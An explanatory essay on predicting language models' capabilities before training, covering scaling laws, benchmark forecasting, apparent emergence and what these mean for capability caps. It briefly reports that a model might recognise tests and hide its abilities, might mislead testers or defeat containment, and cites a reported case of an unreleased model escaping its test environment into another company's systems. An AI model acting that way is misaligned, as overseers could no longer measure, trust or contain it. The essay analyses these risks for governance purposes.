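# Predicting an AI model's capabilities before training, and what this means for capability caps

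## What a capability cap requires a developer to know before training

A capability cap is a rule against building AI models above a stated level of ability. A government could, for example, ban models that can carry out AI research without human help, or models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" automated AI development. About a week later AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which uses the term to mean control over when models above a specified capability level are created.

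Most existing company policies, unlike a cap, let the company build a model past a given capability level if it has the matching safeguards in place. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds, which are defined levels of a particular ability at which a policy requires action. A cap forbids building a model past the limit even with safeguards, so a developer who builds one to find out whether it is over the cap has already broken the rule if it is. To obey the cap, the developer must know roughly what a training run will produce before the run ends, and preferably before it starts.

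### How developers train and measure a model

Developers make a large language model in stages. After collecting and cleaning a huge body of text, they begin pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible fragment, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to prepare it for use. Engineers then add software that lets the model search the web, run code or work through long tasks as an agent.

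Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in all this training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. By 2025 the largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

Loss is the average error of a model's predictions of text, so lower is better. It is usually calculated as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39.

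Capability caps apply to downstream tasks, such as answering questions, writing code or finding security flaws, rather than to loss. Evaluators measure performance on these tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is only an indirect measure of the ability a cap is meant to limit, and it can be a poor one.

### Why a cap needs a forecast

The argument runs as follows.

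1. A capability cap sets its limit on what a model can do.
2. Evaluators can measure what a model can do only once the model exists.
3. A model above the cap may cause harm from the moment it exists, even if its developer never releases it.
4. A developer who waits for the measurement may therefore learn the answer too late, and needs a forecast instead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Its governance team would ideally limit capabilities directly, but *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that a model's capabilities become known only after training, when a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. The team's draft agreement therefore limits training compute.

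The claim about measurement is hard to dispute, and if anything it overstates what tests can show. Tests on a finished model show only what evaluators managed to get it to do, which may be less than what it can do. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that later fine-tuning or added software can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed, and that an advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Developers can also reason from earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments that check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release, but these assessments still need scores from the new model.

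The claim that an unreleased model is dangerous matters more. One way such a model could cause harm is by being stolen. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. CFG cites the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model as a precedent, but it is a weak one because Meta was already sharing the weights with approved researchers. The case is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how easily thieves could take them from a closed company.

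Developers also use their strongest models internally before releasing them to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats this as a path to loss of control, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that companies increasingly rely on such models for AI research while outsiders can see little of it. Testing is also risky, and *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts how an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into another company's systems in July 2026.

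Instead of relying on a forecast, a developer might train a model in a sealed facility, test it and delete the weights if it exceeds the cap. If this worked reliably, a cap would require good security and honest testing, and forecasts would be helpful but not essential. This looks like a reasonable fallback when the cap covers abilities only slightly beyond those of current models. It looks much worse for a model that could defeat the security around it or mislead its testers, and those are among the abilities that a cap's supporters most want to prevent. Forecasts are therefore most needed for the caps with the highest stakes.

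### What a usable forecast contains

A forecast that "the next model will be much better at coding" is too vague for enforcing a cap. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public record behind AI forecasts, sets out conditions for a predicted date to be meaningful. The forecaster must define a checkable target, the past measurements must be comparable, and the stated uncertainty must allow for changes in the measuring instrument. The audit found that benchmark revisions did not always keep the same scale, and that records of capability were seldom linked to records of resources. As a result, forecasters who want to measure how capability grew with compute often do not have both figures for the same model.

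To comply with a capability cap, a developer must forecast the specific capability that the cap limits. If the cap limits skill at cyberattack, for example, a precise prediction of loss or of a general knowledge score helps only if someone has shown how it relates to that skill. The forecast must also specify the conditions of use, since the same weights achieve more with better tools and more computing time. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model over a given time. If a cap doesn't specify those resources and that time, it is unclear which models exceed it.

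The forecast must then give a level that evaluators can compare with the cap, and an error range around it. Suppose the cap is 70% on some benchmark, and a developer predicts that the next model will score 60%. If the errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the model has about a 2% chance of scoring above the cap. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance is about 16%. The developer might well make a different decision at 16% than at 2%, even though the predicted score is the same.

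Finally, the developer needs the answer early enough to shrink the model, change the data, or postpone or stop the run.

To judge before training whether a planned run would exceed a cap, a developer must make several inferences, and different research tests each one. Studies of scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, test whether the size of a run predicts its loss. Work on benchmark scores, including scores that stay near chance in small models and then jump, tests whether loss predicts task performance. Experiments that use small models to predict a large one test both inferences together under a single developer's methods, while studies that pool many companies' models test whether the pattern holds when methods differ. Research on reinforcement learning addresses how much post-training will add. Evaluations of dangerous abilities test whether ordinary benchmark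 scores can predict the ability a cap names. The hardest test is comparing dated forecasts with the models that came out afterwards.

Caputo (2025) argues that when larger pretraining runs drove most progress, scaling laws helped regulators by roughly predicting the capabilities a given run would produce. Since then, a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* says that it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on capability forecasts, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind are investing in forecasting methods.

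### Forecasting before the run and testing during it

Koessler and colleagues count the start of a large training run among the few "go/no-go decisions" from which much of the risk could stem. Changing course is also easiest then, because the developer has not yet spent the compute and no model exists to steal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons were the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The delay shows that a leading company can stop at this point when it chooses to, although the passage mentions no forecast that the model would cross a particular capability level.

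The alternative is to start the run and test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to test during training as well as before and after deployment, and to halt development if worrying abilities emerge before safeguards are ready. *Coordinated Pausing* extends the idea across companies. When one developer's tests uncover a dangerous ability, the others learn of it, and all of them pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. Both approaches detect an ability only after a model has it.

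Checkpoint tests examine the actual model, so evaluators need not extrapolate from much smaller ones. They also show when a run is departing from its forecast. But a checkpoint can already be over the cap when it is tested. A developer can guard against this by stopping far enough below the cap to allow for whatever the model might gain before the next test and whatever post-training will add later. Working out that margin still requires a forecast, though over a shorter range than one made before training.

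How much forecasting helps depends on how smoothly abilities grow. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) notes that loss can fall smoothly during training while an ability arrives abruptly. It proposes that forecasters state in advance when the ability will arrive, attach a calibrated interval (one that contains the true time as often as stated), and report how much warning they give at a fixed rate of false alarms. The paper tested a forecasting rule, frozen beforehand, on ten new runs of a model configuration not used to develop the rule. The interval contained the true arrival time in all ten. The rule also raised no false alarms in 18 runs where the ability had been deliberately blocked from developing.

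A cap would need this kind of scoring, but the samples are small. Using the usual 95% bound, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and no false alarms in 18 runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 15%. The method also forecasts when an ability will appear within a run, while a developer deciding whether to begin one needs to know whether the ability will appear at all.

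### A run wrongly allowed and a run wrongly forbidden

Forecast errors can cause a capability cap to fail in two ways. If the forecast is too low, the developer trains a model that exceeds the limit. If it is too high, the developer or regulator cancels a run whose model would have stayed under the limit. For a forecast of a given quality, a regulator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

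A regulator can weigh the two possible errors by comparing their expected harm. Let p be the forecast probability that the model will exceed the cap, L the harm from wrongly allowing the run, and B the harm from wrongly forbidding it. Allowing the run has an expected harm of p × L, and forbidding it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × B, so allowing it is better only when p is below B/(B + L). If the two errors are equally harmful, the regulator should allow any run that is more likely than not to stay under the cap. If wrongly allowing a run is 99 times worse, the limit on p falls to 1%. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a developer held to 1% would have to aim almost 12 points below the cap. If forecasters could cut the standard deviation to 2 points, the margin would shrink to less than 5. Better forecasts would thus let developers comply with a strict cap while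 giving up less capability.

Supporters of caps think L is enormous. MIRI compares training to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. The AI Futures Project argues that assessments must look forward, because checking afterwards is useless when a single failure is irreversible, and it wants companies to plan for a training run that turns out more capable than expected. But if L is millions of times larger than B, the tolerable probability is so small that no forecast based on a few dozen past models could show that a run meets it. Aviation regulators do work with probabilities of that order. Koessler and colleagues cite a US limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. AI regulators have no comparable experience to draw on. A supporter who thinks L is that large therefore has reason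 to forbid nearly every run near the cap, however good the central forecast.

Critics put more weight on the risk of setting the limit too low. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is "reckless". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but still argues for slowing down. MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would leave a huge amount of value unrealised. Both sides therefore grant that setting the limit too high or too low would do harm.

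Much of the disagreement is about whether the harm from wrongly forbidding a training run can be undone. If every serious developer obeys the same cap, an overly cautious regulator can permit the run a year later, and only a year of benefits is lost. But if a rival not bound by the cap trains the model in the meantime, the lead may be lost permanently. The commentator thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, ties many of the disagreements about pacing to different expectations of how fast capabilities will advance by default. Someone who expects slow progress can treat a model that slightly exceeds the cap as a small error, with time to correct it before the next model, while someone who expects AI systems to speed up AI research has less reason to think there will be time.

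## Why training loss can be extrapolated and task scores are harder

Developers can usually predict a large model's loss far better than its score on any particular task. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, so researchers can train a set of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the planned run. The simplest form of the curve is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, a and b are positive numbers that researchers estimate from the small models.

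E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "She opened the", and even a perfect model could only give each of them the right probability. The other term, aC^(−b), is the loss that more compute can remove. Here a sets the size of the term, and b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose that E is 1.7, b is 0.15 and a run of 10^21 FLOP leaves a removable loss of 0.6, for a total loss of 2.30. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. The law therefore predicts a loss of 2.12 at 10^22 FLOP, 2.00 at 10^23 and 1.91 at 10^24.

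### How researchers established the law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from just 768 parameters, or weights, to 1.5 billion. Most were Transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and predicts. When the model size suited the compute budget, loss fell by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. The network's shape had little effect on loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. Their formula had no E, the term for a minimum loss, although they noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

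Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted a law that separates model size from the amount of text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from the model being too small to capture every pattern in language, and the third is the loss from training on a limited amount of text.

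The compute law follows from this one. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget C must choose between a larger model and more text. With the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula makes both terms shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so they combine into a single term aC^(−b) with b = αβ/(α+β). The compute law therefore assumes that the developer uses the best split. Many companies instead train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model costs less to run, and they need the two-variable version.

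Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to split compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it as a run proceeds. Kaplan's team lowered it on the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

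Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their own advice by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of an earlier model, Gopher, on four times as much text with the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. This matters for a capability cap because a loss law predicts the loss from a given amount of compute under the recipe that produced the small models. A developer who finds a better recipe can get a stronger model from the same compute.

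### What has to stay the same

The data, the architecture and the training recipe must therefore stay the same from the small models to the large one. Kaplan and colleagues note that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and the method of splitting text into tokens, and have no fundamental meaning.

When developers keep the training recipe fixed, loss forecasts can be very accurate. Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes Delphi, a family of models that share one recipe. Before training the largest model, the group registered a forecast of its final loss. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run.

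The small models also need careful tuning of their hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. They could see no law after trying 4 combinations of settings at each size. A rough one appeared after 64, and an accurate one only after 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a poorly tuned set of small models can put the whole curve in the wrong place.

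Even with good tuning, the loss floor E is hard to estimate statistically. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of E varied greatly. Small models' losses are far above the floor, so they provide little information about where it is.

A second hypothetical law shows how much this can matter. The earlier example had E at 1.7 and b at 0.15, while this one has E at 1.5, b at 0.121 and a removable loss of 0.8 at 10^21 FLOP. Between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, their predicted losses never differ by more than 0.01, so a researcher with slightly noisy data could not choose between them. At 10^23 FLOP, the first law predicts a loss of 2.00 and the second predicts 1.96. How much this gap of 0.04 matters depends on how it affects the abilities that a cap limits.

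### From loss to a task score

Forecasters often answer that question in two steps, predicting loss from compute and then the task score from loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this by training a "ladder" of small models with the same architecture and data mix as the target model. They first fit Hoffmann's formula to the ladder's losses. They then fit a curve relating accuracy to loss, using data from the small models and their checkpoints.

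Predictions that go from compute to loss to task score can use a loss closer to the ability in question than the average over general text. Bhagia and colleagues mostly use the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses a similar measure. It relates compute to the loss on correct answers, then relates that loss to accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The second step also includes older Llama 2 models, which had used a different data mix and tokenizer. Including them added points at higher compute but relaxed the rule that data should stay fixed.

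The usual curve for the second step is S-shaped. It is flat at high loss, where weak models score about as well as guessing, climbs somewhere in the middle, and flattens again where very strong models get nearly everything right.

Take a hypothetical test with four choices per question, where

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp((L − 2.0)/0.05))

The 0.25 is the score from guessing and the 0.75 is the room above it. The 2.0 is the loss at which a model is halfway up the curve, and the 0.05 controls how steep the climb is. The first example law from above then gives these forecasts:

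| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.30 | 25.2% |
| 10^22 | 2.12 | 30.7% |
| 10^23 | 2.00 | 62.5% |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 88.8% |

The drop in loss gets smaller with every row, yet the largest jump in accuracy comes between the second row and the third.

### How errors grow between the steps

At 10^23 FLOP, the forecast is a loss of 2.0 and an accuracy of 62.5%. If the true loss is 2.05, accuracy is about 45%, and if it is 1.95, accuracy is about 80%. An error of 2.5% in either direction in the loss therefore changes the score across a range of 35 points. The two laws that fit the small models about equally well also give very different accuracies here, since the second law's loss of 1.96 corresponds to an accuracy of about 77%.

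Near the middle of this curve, a change of 0.01 in loss changes accuracy by about 3.75 points. A loss forecast as good as Marin's, which was within 0.2%, would be off by about 0.004, or 1.5 points of accuracy. That would be good enough for many purposes, provided the curve is right.

The curve relating loss to score is also an estimate. If its midpoint were at a loss of 1.95 instead of 2.0, the model would score 45% instead of the forecast 62.5%, even if the loss forecast were perfect. Suppose a cap forbids scores above 70% on this test. If errors in the loss forecast have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the curve is exact, the chance of exceeding the cap is about 2%. If the curve adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the chance rises to about 6%.

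The steeper the curve relating loss to accuracy, the more an error in the loss forecast affects the accuracy forecast. Bhagia and colleagues' loss forecast for a 13-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge was off by 9.4%, and the resulting accuracy forecast was off by 17.5%. For the same model on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the loss forecast was off by 18.5% but the accuracy forecast by only 4.7%. A flat curve may explain the second result, though errors in the two steps can also happen to cancel. A regulator should not count on either, because a cap set partway up a benchmark's scale may well fall where the curve is steep.

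The flat lower end causes a different problem. On a test of 1,000 four-choice questions, scores from guessing vary by about 1.4 points around 25%, so nobody could distinguish the 25.2% in the table from guessing. A developer who could train only models of that size could not tell from their scores where the climb begins. This is one reason some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made benchmark questions easier by degrees, for instance by showing the model part of a worked solution. Small models that scored near zero on the original questions then scored higher, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fitted one S-shaped curve relating accuracy to both model size and help, then set the help to zero to forecast how larger models would score on the original test. Across two mathematics benchmarks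 and a set of very hard expert questions, this cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method requires a benchmark with known solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, and a developer may have neither for an ability that no existing model has.

Others would drop the middle step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that two-step forecasts compound the errors of both stages, and fit accuracy directly to compute:

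−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. This formula also gives an S-shaped curve, but has only two numbers to estimate. On Krajewski and colleagues' own models, it extrapolated better than the two-step method. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors above 30 points when predicting accuracy in one step. The choice of formula therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps. Krajewski and colleagues also keep the data and the ratio of text to model size fixed, and they fit the formula only to models that score at least 5 points above guessing. Their method avoids one source of error but doesn't solve the problem of the curve's flat lower end.

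### Why multiple-choice scores follow compute less closely

Using an S-shaped curve assumes that loss and accuracy are tightly linked. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how evaluators calculate a multiple-choice score and found that the link to compute weakens over the course of the calculation.

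1. The evaluator records the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.
2. The evaluator converts this back into a probability, measured against everything the model could have written.
3. The evaluator divides that probability by the total for all the listed choices, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. The model gets the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

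Schaeffer and colleagues applied this to five families of openly available models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they measured how strongly the result at each stage correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, their main example, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage does not change the ranking of the models, so it did not lower rank correlations. At the third stage the proportion fell to about 40%, and it fell further at the fourth. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

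Performance becomes harder to predict once the calculation includes the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 among three wrong ones. If each gets 0.2, the model answers correctly. If one gets 0.5 and the others 0.05 each, it answers incorrectly. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know the probabilities the model will give to both the correct answer and the most likely wrong one.

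These fluctuations need not cancel over a large benchmark. On 100 questions like the one above, a model scores 100% if it always spreads the wrong probability evenly, but 50% if it concentrates that probability on one wrong answer in half of them. The average probability of the correct answer is 0.4 in both cases. Replacing right-or-wrong marking with the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities, does not help much, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

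Forecasters could try to predict the probability of each wrong answer separately. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect choices tend to rise together as compute grows, which gives this approach some support. But the probability on the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the correct one.

This study is better evidence for the cause of the unpredictability than for its size. Its largest model had only 13 billion parameters. It also measured correlations for single questions, and a whole benchmark can follow a fairly smooth curve even when many of its questions do not, as the fits by Krajewski and colleagues show. The mechanism depends on a list of wrong answers, and tasks such as writing code or planning a cyberattack have no such list. Those tasks bring other difficulties, such as exact-match scoring, which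 gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

### What average loss hides

Loss is predictable partly because it is averaged over so much text that chance has little effect on it. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on a test set of about 660 million tokens. But most of those tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability that a cap might limit.

Two models can have nearly the same average loss on a 1,000-token text even if one is much better at predicting the 10 tokens that require careful reasoning. If the first model has a loss of 2.0 on every token, and the second has a loss of 1.0 on the 10 reasoning tokens and 2.01 on the rest, both average about 2.0. But the second model gives the correct reasoning tokens a probability of 37%, compared with 14% for the first.

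Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) show in *Capability Salience Vector* that such differences arise in practice. They trained two series of models with the same architecture and text sources, changing only the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. They also found publicly available models with the same average loss but different task scores.

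Their remedy is to weight the tokens. A small language model with an added scoring layer assigns each token in a sample of text an importance for a particular benchmark. The researchers calculate the weighted loss for many models, fit an S-shaped curve from it to the benchmark score, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat. They used more than 50 open models, fitting the weights on smaller ones and testing on larger ones such as Llama 3 70B. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors they report gives the following typical errors, in percentage points:

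| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Average loss | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8 | 27 | 31 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 6 | 16 | 19 |
| CMMLU (Chinese knowledge) | 6 | 16 | 19 |

Weighting the tokens helped greatly on every benchmark except HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better. When Ge and colleagues visualised the weights for BBH, the heavily weighted tokens tended to be those where the model had to work something out from context. The loss on correct answers did worst on every benchmark, which the researchers attributed to differences in the models' training data. This is a reason for caution when forecasters use that loss across several companies' models, but it is weaker evidence about using it within one family.

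These numbers cover only the second step, because Ge and colleagues measured the loss of finished models instead of predicting it from compute. They also needed benchmark scores from many existing models to learn the weights, and no such scores would exist for a dangerous ability that no model yet has.

Researchers disagree about how well average loss predicts a model's abilities when the training data stay fixed. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. They accept that changing the data breaks this relationship. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites work in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially in task performance. Even if Lourie and colleagues are right, the relationship is of limited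 use for a capability cap, because companies routinely change their training data between generations of models.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that averaging discards useful information. The researchers trained a neural network to forecast how a language model's task scores would change over the rest of its training. The network's inputs are the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens and the model's task scores so far. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. They also built one version that received only the average probability and another that received no loss information. The version with no loss information did better than the one with the average in eight of the ten task groups listed,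 and the full network beat both in all ten.

The network had an advantage in this comparison because its inputs included each model's actual scores from the first fifth of the training run. A developer would not have those scores before training starts.

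## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some tests, models of many sizes score no better than guessing, but a larger one does well. Researchers usually call this emergence. "Apparent emergence" is more cautious, because researchers disagree about whether the ability itself jumps or only the score. Either way, a developer could exceed a cap on such an ability with a training run that seemed safe based on all earlier scores.

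### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results.

OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, even as training compute increased by several orders of magnitude. The 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, did clearly better. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less scored no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP scored well above it. Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, required even more compute. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, still scored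 at chance, and Google's PaLM scored above it at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Wei and colleagues inferred that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. People can easily misread a lack of improvement as models grow. When GPT-3 did poorly on the Word in Context benchmark, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Two years later, PaLM succeeded with the same general design and more compute.

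But the definition requires only that small models lack the ability and large ones have it. That makes the ability unpredictable only if forecasters have no evidence besides the scores. Wei and colleagues found a hint of other evidence in six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Small models' loss on the correct answers was already improving with scale while their scores stayed near chance. This did not show at what scale the scores would rise, though.

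"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also warned that the scale at which an ability appears can change. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and used more training compute, did not. Better training data may have been one reason. If a regulator set a compute limit at the point where an ability first appeared, later models could therefore gain that ability while staying below the limit.

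### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. (Schaeffer also led the later study of multiple-choice scores described above.) Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and it earns credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, its chance of success is p^n. For a task with 20 steps:

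| Success per step | Average number of correct steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The average number of correct steps rises from 16 to 19.8, which looks like modest progress, but the model goes from almost never completing the whole task to completing it most of the time.

A small test makes the jump look sharper. If each task requires 20 correct steps, a model that gets 80% of steps right would score zero on a test of 100 tasks about 31% of the time. A model that gets 50% of steps right would succeed about once in a million attempts, so no practical test could distinguish it from a model with no ability.

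Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule could explain these jumps, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the strict measure. The researchers also made image models that improved gradually seem to gain an ability suddenly, by requiring several correct classifications in a row.

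Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This suggests that the scoring rules produced the jumps, but if most of the tests used those two rules, most of the jumps would have appeared under them anyway. They claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

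The steps in real tasks are not independent, which matters a good deal for agents. If a model can tell when a step has failed and try it once more, its success rate per step rises from 80% to 96%, and its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 1% to 44%. Better error-checking could produce a jump in task success even if the model became no better at any single step.

Son, Ko and Choi (2025) looked at the steps directly in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*. They wrote a program that generates puzzles about Korean holidays, calendars, ages and zodiac signs, with worked solutions of up to seven steps. They gave 100 puzzles to 20 models, and GPT-4o marked where the error occurred in each wrong answer. Models below a training compute threshold, which the researchers put at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, solved almost none of the puzzles. Above it, scores rose sharply, up to 45% for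 OpenAI's o1.

Son and colleagues then set aside the five best models and fitted a straight line to the others' accuracy at each step. The lines predicted the best models' accuracy on every intermediate step but not on the last. For the zodiac puzzles, the last step was simple division, which is not a new ability for a large model. Son and colleagues therefore suggested that errors had accumulated from step to step, and that splitting the puzzles into finer steps would reveal steady progress at every step.

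That is a plausible reading, but they did not show that the step forecasts could be combined into a correct forecast of the final answer. A straight line fitted to final scores near zero will stay near zero, however much models are improving on the individual steps. The best models also included o1, which benefits from extra computation when answering, so training compute may not be the right scale for comparing it with the others. For a developer who has to comply with a cap, the study is as much a warning as a reassurance, because the forecast failed on the final answer, the only step that determined whether the model had solved the puzzle.

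A flat average can also hide two trends that cancel out. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes work by Wu and Lo, who sorted benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, their scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while their scores on the easy ones rose, fell and then rose again. The overall score barely changed until scores on both groups were rising. Wu and Lo forecast the rise better by fitting the groups separately than by fitting one S-shaped curve. But their method needs existing results to establish which questions are hard, and a forecaster may not have those for a new ability.

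### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Berti and colleagues think the scoring explanation is overstated. Counting wrong tokens can be a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, it has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that GPT-3's accuracy on some arithmetic problems still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% as the models grew, and that a logarithmic scale made the rise look gentler.

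This shows that the score jumped, which nobody disputes, but it is weaker evidence that the jump was unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues had only four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Even a gradual increase can look sudden when there are no measurements in between.

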